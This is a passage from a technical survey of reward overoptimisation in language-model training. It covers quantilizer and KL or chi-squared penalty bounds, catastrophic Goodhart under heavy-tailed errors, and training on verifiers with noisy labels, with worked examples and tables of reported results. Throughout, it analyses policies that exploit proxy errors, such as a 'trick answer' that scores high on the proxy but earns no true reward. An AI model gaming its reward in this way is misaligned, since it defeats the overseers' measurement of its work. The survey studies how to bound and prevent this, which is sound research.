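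With only three answers, fixing the mean, standard deviation and correlation leaves two possible true rewards. One is the reward in the table. Under the other, ordinary answers are worth 0.50, good ones 0.97 and the trick answer 2.35. The 0.98 is the quantilizer's reward under the second. The policy with the best guarantee gives 98.6% good answers and 1.4% trick answers, which guarantees a reward of 0.986. Overseers who knew that no answer is worth more than 1 could rule out the second reward and would have no reason to give trick answers. A correlation captures little of what overseers may know about individual answers.

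The sharper formula does not certify any additional policies, because both bounds are positive exactly when $P$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The 0.1-quantilizer meets this condition for any correlation above about 0.04, because it moves almost straight along the proxy. The proxy-maximising policy would need a correlation above 0.99. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on the policy as well as on the proxy's quality.

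Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the exact worst case in the same five environments. These policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the occupancy penalty, and their true rewards remained competitive. The better worst-case rewards are partly expected, since the method optimises them directly. In a less circular test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 random true rewards at each of several correlations. Each reward was a weighted sum of known features such as commute time and acceleration. The worst-case policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

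They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is such a weighted sum, which shrinks the class of possible true rewards. The resulting policies did best against the worst reward in that smaller class, but their advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features left out of training. Someone who understands the task has to choose the features, and the researchers said they lacked the medical knowledge to do this for the glucose simulator.

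### Unvisited actions and unmeasured correlations

None of these bounds applies to a policy that does something the base policy never does. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of such actions, so it can be arbitrarily low, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, which makes the divergence finite, but it can still be too large for the bounds to be useful. Suppose a policy always gives one particular answer, which the base policy gives with a probability of one in a trillion, and gains five standard deviations of proxy reward. An improvement in true reward would be guaranteed only if the correlation were within about one part in 80 billion of 1.

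An infinite penalty should in principle keep a policy away from unvisited actions, but nobody can compute the occupancy ratio in a large environment. Both papers estimate it with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original occupancy penalty still visited states and actions outside the base policy's range because the discriminator had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem. The discriminator flagged no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but the researchers warn that it may have failed to recognise rare events. They also had to exclude flagged trajectories from their worst-case figures, because the worst case on those trajectories has no limit.

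The other gap is that the real correlation $r$ is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values of $r$ for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A value chosen this way is a training setting rather than an estimate of the real correlation, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the real correlation is lower. They acknowledge that without knowing $r$, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

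Measuring $r$ requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and rare errors distort the result. An auditor who scores 100 answers in the running example will probably miss the trick answer. The proxy and the true reward then agree on the whole sample, so the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the movement penalty vanishes. The bound then implies a true reward of 1.2 for the proxy-maximising policy, which actually earns 0. If the sample does include one trick answer, the measured correlation is about 0.70. This is well below the real figure, but it would at least give the developers a reason not to maximise the proxy.

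## Does the usual KL penalty give a guarantee?

The KL penalty in ordinary language-model training does limit the damage, but the limit is useful only when large errors are extremely rare under the base policy. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of each probability ratio, so a policy can make a rare answer much more likely while increasing the penalty only slightly. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the trick answer has a chi-squared divergence of 999, but a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

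### The policy that the penalty produces

Training with a penalty of weight $b$ tries to maximise $J_{\hat R}(\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$. The policy that achieves this multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the proxy reward:

$$\pi_b(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\hat R/b}\big].$$

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives this formula with Lagrange multipliers. A quicker check is to take its logarithm and average over the answers of any policy $\pi$, which gives

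$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b).$$

The term $b\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_b$, so $\pi_b$ is the only optimal policy.

| Weight b | Ordinary | Good | Trick | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.01 |
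| 0.2 | 42.1% | 56.4% | 1.5% | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 88.0% | 6.6% | 0.986 | 0.907 | 2.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 64.4% | 35.5% | 1.071 | 0.645 | 3.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.199 | 0.004 | 6.86 |

A penalty weight of $b = 0.1$ happens to be almost exactly the best choice, but at $b \approx 0.0455$, a little less than half that weight, the true reward has already dropped below the base policy's 0.549. Good answers start out 99 times as common as the trick, but the trick scores 0.2 more on the proxy, so the penalised policy multiplies the trick's odds relative to good answers by $e^{0.2/b}$. That factor reaches 99 at $b \approx 0.0435$, where the trick becomes as common as good answers. The proxy reward rises steadily as $b$ falls, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees improvement throughout.

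The trick answer gains probability at every KL weight in the table. More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{\hat R/b}$ over the base policy's answers. As $b$ shrinks, the highest-scoring answers dominate this correlation, so a behaviour with a low average score can still become more common if it is over-represented among them.

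Gans separates the proxy into a true part and a spurious part, $\hat R = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,s$, where $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable and $s$ is a feature that raters happen to reward. The penalised policy then multiplies each base probability by $e^{\alpha q/b}$ and by $e^{(1-\alpha)s/b}$, and the spurious factor can dominate when $b$ is small. In his example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and there are three possible answers:

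| Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy's correlation with acceptability under the base policy is 0.88. As $b$ approaches zero, average acceptability first rises from the base policy's 0.743 to about 0.86, but then falls to 0.4 despite this high correlation. It is below 0.743 only when $b$ is less than about 0.008. The example shows that a weak enough penalty can leave the trained policy worse than the base policy, but it is little evidence about whether developers use penalties that weak.

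### What a KL limit does guarantee

The identity above also yields a bound. Replace $\hat R/b$ with any function $g$ of the answer. Since a KL divergence is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{g}].$$

This is the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*. Now let $d = \hat R - R$ be the proxy's error and set $g = d/b$. The inequality says that the average error under the trained policy is at most $b\,\mathrm{KL} + b\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{d/b}]$. The penalised policy's proxy reward also exceeds the base policy's by at least $b\,\mathrm{KL}$, because training could have stayed at the base policy and paid no penalty. When we subtract the error from the proxy reward, the KL terms cancel:

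$$J_R(\pi_{\text{base}}) - J_R(\pi_b) \le b\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{d/b}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[d].$$

So a KL penalty does cap the shortfall, under an assumption about the exponential average of the errors. In the running example, the cap is 0.001 at $b = 1$ and 0.07 at $b = 0.2$. At $b = 0.1$ it is 0.51, which allows a true reward as low as 0.04, although the policy earns 0.91. At $b = 0.05$ the cap exceeds 0.549, so it doesn't exclude any possible true reward.

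The right-hand side is never negative, so this version cannot certify an improvement. A developer who measures the policy's KL divergence and optimises the multiple of $d$ in the inequality can sometimes certify one. At $b = 0.2$, this guarantees a true reward of at least 0.59. But the calculation requires the exponential average, which rare answers dominate. At $b = 0.1$ the trick answer contributes 163 of an average of about 164, so an audit that missed the trick would put the average at 1.

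If the errors all lie in an interval of width $w$, Hoeffding's lemma gives a cruder bound on the shortfall, $w^2/(8b)$. With $w = 1.2$, the bound is 0.18 at $b = 1$ and 1.8 at $b = 0.1$.

Mroueh applies the same inequality directly to the reward. If the reward's distribution under the base policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a policy with KL divergence $K$ from the base policy can change the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in either direction. For a true reward between 0 and 1, this limits the loss to $\sqrt{K/2}$, however bad the proxy is. Keeping the KL divergence within 0.02 nats therefore keeps the loss to at most 0.1. In the running example, the bound is uninformative above 0.6 nats, and the best penalised policy has a KL divergence of 2.05 nats.

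### Heavy-tailed errors

The exponential average can also be infinite. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$, as with power laws. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

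To construct one, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers scoring above $t$ from its base value $p_t$ to $c/t$. Those answers each score more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average proxy reward approaches zero as $t$ increases. Suppose the reference policy gives answers with a proxy reward of at least $t$ with probability $p_t = 1/t^3$, and $t$ is a million. A policy that gives such answers once in 10,000 times raises the average proxy reward by about 100 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with $p_t = e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 100 nats.

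A light-tailed true reward can hardly change when the divergence is this small. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this result, where the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true reward stays at the base policy's level. "Catastrophic" here refers to the lack of any gain in true reward. Because the true reward doesn't fall below the base policy's, the shortfall in this limit is zero, though the regret may be large.

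The proof carries over to language models because each step appends a piece of text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. It doesn't show that training finds these policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that they are only one family of high-scoring policies, and think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, perhaps along with the true reward. The problem can't arise when the proxy is bounded, as with a verifier that marks answers 0 or 1. But capping a reward can do harm where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent would learn to ignore huge losses.

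The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider selecting only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected outputs' average true reward approaches the base average as the threshold rises.

### Light tails are not enough

The positive theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes that the true reward has no upper limit, and that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The exponential weight $e^{\hat R/b}$ is the product of $e^{R/b}$ and $e^{d/b}$, and because the error is independent, its factor $e^{d/b}$ does not change the distribution of true rewards. For example, if the true reward and the error are normal with variances 1 and 4, the penalised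 policy gains $1/b$ in true reward and $5/b$ in proxy reward. Four fifths of the proxy gain is error, but the true reward still keeps growing as $b$ falls.

This result depends mostly on the error being independent of the true reward. In the running example, the errors are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, but the penalised policy still collapses because the one large error falls on the worst answer. Unbiased errors aren't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre outputs. As the threshold for selecting outputs rises, their true reward tends to 1, the top of the range where errors occur. Kwa and colleagues give the limit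 as 0, but the true reward stops growing in either case.

They examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case real reward models resemble. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

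This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, which are old and small. But it concerns the tail of the reward, so the tail of the error can only be inferred, and no search could cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also admit that independence probably fails in practice. Their theorem predicts no decline when errors are light-tailed and independent, but earlier experiments found one.

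### The measured rise and fall

Those experiments come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models to predict it, and then optimised against the proxies. As Mroueh recounts, the gold reward first rose with KL divergence and then declined, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling. Researchers call this decline *overoptimisation*. In the running example, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 2 nats and is below the base policy's from 3.7 nats onward.

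The early rise was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, which matches the ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ that no training algorithm can exceed for a given base policy and reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a related upper limit for a softened best-of-n, with an extra term for the proxy's error. These results give upper limits on how much training can gain, so they can't show that a policy is safe.

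Mroueh explains the decline by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence. If the policies optimised for the proxy and for the true reward move about equally far, the true gain is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K} - \delta K$ for some constant $\delta$. This bound peaks at $K = \sigma^2/2\delta^2$ and reaches zero at four times that divergence. The formula reproduces the observed shape, but only because the overestimate is assumed to grow.

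*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tracks gold reward and KL divergence over repeated rounds of training. Some of its runs overoptimised so strongly that the tested ways of initialising the next round's policy could not recover them, and a curve averaged over runs can hide such failures.

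### The case for chi-squared

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak. If rewards span a range $R_{\max}$, a KL-penalised policy can make an answer up to about $e^{R_{\max}/b}$ times as likely as the base policy does. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this factor to about $1 + R_{\max}/b$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the factors are about 22,000 and 11. The chi-squared penalty therefore imposes roughly the kind of cap that is built into a quantilizer.

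The next table compares the KL penalty with a plain chi-squared penalty on the running example. Following Huang and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty is $b$ times half the chi-squared divergence.

| Weight b | True reward, KL penalty | True reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

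The chi-squared penalty is more conservative than the KL penalty at high weights, but its best result is better, and the trained policy still beats the base policy at a weight of 0.001. The trick answer outweighs the good ones only when $b$ falls below about 0.0004.

Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version changes one term in DPO and keeps a KL component for technical reasons. They prove that its regret against any comparison policy is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of preference comparisons and $C$ is one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence. The data need to cover only that policy well, as with the cautious learner in *Pointwise or Pairwise*.

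The paper shows the benefit with an example in which the base policy takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time. Two other actions each have probability $1/2n$; one is worth 1 and the other 0, and the data may well contain neither. The remaining actions are worth 0. Suppose $n$ is 10,000 and the learner wrongly believes that the bad rare action is the valuable one. A KL-penalised policy stays within about 0.0125 of the safe action's value only for weights between roughly 0.094 and 0.129. A plain chi-squared penalty does so for weights from 0.001 to 0.25. A well-chosen KL weight works here too, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no KL weight works.

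Their theorem assumes that the labels come from the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model, so the guarantee covers errors caused by scarce data but not by biased annotators. The bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best weight depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. They also prove that if no single score underlies people's preferences, no method can guarantee success from good coverage of one optimal policy alone.

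They tested the method by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline.

| Weight b | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the top row, the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared version does better with longer training or a weaker penalty. Part of that advantage arises because the two versions are compared at the same $b$, where the chi-squared version stays closer to the base policy. The experiment is better evidence that the chi-squared version is robust to poor settings than that it reaches a higher peak quality.

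More recent theory suggests that KL regularisation can work with limited coverage if the learner uses cautious reward estimates. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reviews results for the usual KL penalty. Without cautious estimates, the known guarantees need either coverage of all policies or an amount of data that grows exponentially with $1/b$. Cautious estimates remove the exponential factor and require coverage of only a single policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports the same improvement for a method that learns the long-term value of actions. These results are upper bounds on the data required, so the exponential factor may partly come from how the proofs work. They also measure success by the KL-penalised objective, and again concern errors from limited data.

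Some developers may not use a KL penalty at all. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that other researchers argue for dropping it, to let the model explore more and to save memory. The formula for $\pi_b$ then offers no protection, because as $b$ goes to zero, $\pi_b$ approaches the policy that maximises the proxy.

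## When do random errors in the labels average out?

If the errors in the labels are random, a policy that maximises the proxy with no penalty can still earn the best possible true reward. Random errors weaken the signal without changing which answers score higher, so they mainly mean that the policy needs more data or longer training.

### Learning from flipped labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from noisy examples*, analysed the simplest case, which researchers now call *random classification noise*. A learner sees examples with yes-or-no labels and has to find the rule behind them, but each label flips independently with probability $\eta$, which is less than one half. The correct rule then disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples disagrees with

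$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\varepsilon.$$

The correct rule still has the fewest disagreements on average, but its lead is only $1-2\eta$ times what it would be with clean labels. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the data needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. For $N$ candidate rules, Angluin and Laird prove that

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

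examples are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule with the fewest disagreements is then wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Noise of 40% multiplies the requirement by 25, and noise of 49% by 2,500. At 50% the labels contain no information.

Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can fail if the two kinds of error have different rates. If the false-positive rate is $f_+$ and the false-negative rate is $f_-$, then $J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$. When $f_+$ is 0.6 and $f_-$ is 0.1, most wrong answers are labeled "right", and the rule with the fewest disagreements marks every answer right. The labels are still informative, because right answers get that label 90% of the time and wrong ones only 60%.

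Natarajan and colleagues (2013) solve this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let $\ell_1$ be the model's loss on an answer if the answer is right, and $\ell_0$ its loss if the answer is wrong. The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-f_+)\,\ell_1 - f_-\,\ell_0}{J}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-f_-)\,\ell_0 - f_+\,\ell_1}{J},$$

where training uses $\tilde\ell_1$ if the noisy label is "right" and $\tilde\ell_0$ if it is "wrong". Suppose $f_+$ is 0.1, $f_-$ is 0.3, and the model's loss on some answer is 0.2 or 1.6:

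| | Label "right" | Label "wrong" | Average if truly right | Average if truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| Corrected loss | −0.5 | 1.83 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning it is right on average in both cases, but it is also noisier. If the answer is truly right, the standard deviation of the loss rises from 0.64 to 1.07, a factor of $1/J$. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the factor would be 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) extends the method to rewards with more than two levels. The extension needs an invertible matrix of how often each true level appears as each observed level.

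### Why the best policy stays the same

Now let a policy give a right answer with probability $s$, and let the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The policy's expected proxy reward is

$$(1-f_-)\,s + f_+\,(1-s) = f_+ + J\,s.$$

The difference in proxy reward between two policies is therefore $J$ times the difference in their accuracy. If $J$ is positive, the proxy ranks all policies correctly, and the policy that maximises it has no regret. In the three-answer example, suppose only good answers count as right, and the verifier accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of the others. A policy that always gives good answers then scores 0.9, while one that always gives ordinary or trick answers scores 0.2. The $2e$ bound would allow a regret of 0.4 here, because it has to cover errors that all favour one bad answer.

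If the error rates differ between prompts, the proxy can misrank imperfect policies. Suppose $J$ is 0.9 for arithmetic and 0.1 for geometry, and the prompts are split evenly between the two. A policy change that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points in arithmetic and lowers it by 50 in geometry reduces overall accuracy by 20 points but increases the proxy reward by 0.02. Answering everything correctly still earns the highest proxy reward, if the model is capable of it.

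### How noise changes the course of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens during training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong. Their *mean-field* analysis replaces each random update with its average and lets the steps become very small. Once GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, right answers have an average advantage of $J/\sigma$ over wrong ones. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong way of answering, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

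$$\dot p = -c\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and if $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1. Noise thus affects the rate of learning but not the policy's eventual fate, provided the base policy sometimes gives a right answer. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

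That estimate is optimistic for small groups. Random variation in which answers are sampled during training also moves the policy, and label noise weakens the average update without reducing this variation. Keeping the variation equally small relative to the average update takes about $1/J^2$ times as many samples, as in Angluin and Laird's result.

With a KL penalty, noise in the verdicts can permanently lower accuracy instead of only slowing learning. Adding the constant $f_+$ to every reward doesn't affect the penalised policy, so training on noisy verdicts with penalty weight $b$ gives the same policy as training on correct verdicts with weight $b/J$. With $J = 0.5$, the effective penalty doubles. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for GRPO, in which noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles but leaves it above the base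 policy's. For a base policy that is right 20% of the time and a penalty weight of 1, the paper's formula shows training settling at 68% accuracy with a perfect verifier and 46% with the error rates in the loss example.

### False positives against false negatives

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped a test suite's verdicts at random and used no KL penalty. The table shows the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

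| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ had the predicted effect, but 1,410 training steps were too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the last stage of learning, when the error rate shrinks as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer and as $1/t$ otherwise. But those rates imply that the error rate should shrink faster when the verifier makes only false positives, and the runs with that verifier did worse.

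The early stage of training gives a better explanation. When accuracy is low, a verifier with only false negatives accepts few answers, so $\sigma$ is small and each accepted answer gets a large advantage. If accuracy is 12.8% on every problem, the formula gives right answers an average advantage 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. With the experiment's groups of eight answers, the factor falls to about 1.25, because most groups contain no accepted answer and provide no training signal.

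The same formula predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives once accuracy exceeds 50%. This may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite result, with false negatives lowering accuracy faster than false positives, for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the easier, grade-school problems of GSM8K. Sampling many more answers per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap between noisy and clean training. This is evidence against the idea that computing power can replace a good verifier. It tests the mean-field prediction less directly, because larger groups mainly reduce random variation from sampling, whereas the prediction concerns the number of steps.

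### How much random noise has training tolerated?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. For a random share of questions, they reversed the reward of every sampled answer. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed with 50% of questions reversed, where $J$ is zero.

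Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi point out that it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the labels on 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. Sampling luck could also contribute, because training has few chances to average out label errors when the model rarely finds a right answer.

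Qwen's tolerance may also be due more to the model itself than to the nature of the noise. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, so labels can't have mattered much for most of that gain. Accuracy then fell as the model's reasoning grew too long to finish.

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, completely random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards divert less credit from right answers when most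 of a model's answers are already right. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models withstand spurious rewards on tasks they already fit well. Good results under noise on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a new or harder task would tolerate the same error rate.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. When they reversed the test results for whole groups of answers up to 20% of the time, the average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean result of 0.890. It fell by 2.0 points at 30% and substantially at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise allows a loss of 2.9 points. They also kept a noise-free penalty for omitting the code block, so some of the improvement may be better formatting.

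They also compared ways of applying the same 10% error rate, mostly with one or two runs each. The best scores were:

| What each error reverses | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean verifier) | 0.900 |
| All results for a group of answers | 0.891 |
| One test, for every answer in a group | 0.893 |
| All tests for a single answer | 0.864 |
| One test for a single answer | 0.854 |

All four kinds of noise change an answer's expected reward by the same formula, so $J$ alone can't explain the differences. Reversing every label in a group reverses every advantage in it. On average, the advantages are then $1-2\eta$ times the clean ones, and a group in which every answer is right still produces no update. But if each label is reversed independently with a probability of 10%, a group of eight right answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one rejected answer, which the update then penalizes.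 Groups in which every answer is right become more common as the policy improves. These results contradict Lv and colleagues' assumption that reversing individual labels would do little harm beyond slowing training.

El Mansouri and colleagues also reversed individual verdicts, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. They used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, either of which can cause noise to lower the final accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the main runs also omitted clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test with noisy labels, adding clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points.

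### Correcting the update

Someone who knows both error rates can replace each reward $r$ with $(r-f_+)/J$, which equals the correct reward on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a *backward* correction. It has no effect if applied before GRPO standardises the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it afterwards. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with correct verdicts.

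The table gives some of their Dr. GRPO results, as percentages of problems solved. MATH, like GSM8K, is a set of maths problems.

| Model and test | False positives, false negatives | Correct verdicts | Noisy verdicts | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
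| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction helped in every row. When it uses one pair of error rates for all prompts, it only multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by $1/J$, so a developer could get the same update by multiplying the KL weight by $J$ and taking larger steps. It removes the bias relative to the KL penalty but not the randomness, so accuracy at high noise stays well below the clean result.

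The sizes of the gains are also uncertain. For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues included a version that corrects the rewards and then divides by the corrected rewards' standard deviation. By their algebra, this should be equivalent to no correction, but with one real reward model it scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run scored 76.5%. The full correction scored 79.1%, and its 2.6-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than the 3.7-point difference between the two methods that should be equivalent.

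Estimating real error rates requires labelled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems and altered numbers in half of the correct solutions, which gave them 747 right and 747 wrong answers. One reward model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the right ones. They prove that estimating $J$ to a given relative accuracy takes a number of labels proportional to $1/J^2$. With 747 answers of each kind, their theorem guarantees $J$ only to within about 0.11 at 95% confidence. A policy's own mistakes may also differ from solutions with altered numbers, and the reward model may accept them at a different rate. The largest gains with estimated rates were 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code.

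Cai and colleagues' *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate. To see why one rate can be enough, give accepted answers a weight of $f_-$ and rejected answers a weight of $-(1-f_-)$. A right answer's average weight is then

$$(1-f_-)\,f_- - f_-\,(1-f_-) = 0,$$

and a wrong answer's is

$$f_+f_- - (1-f_+)(1-f_-) = -J.$$

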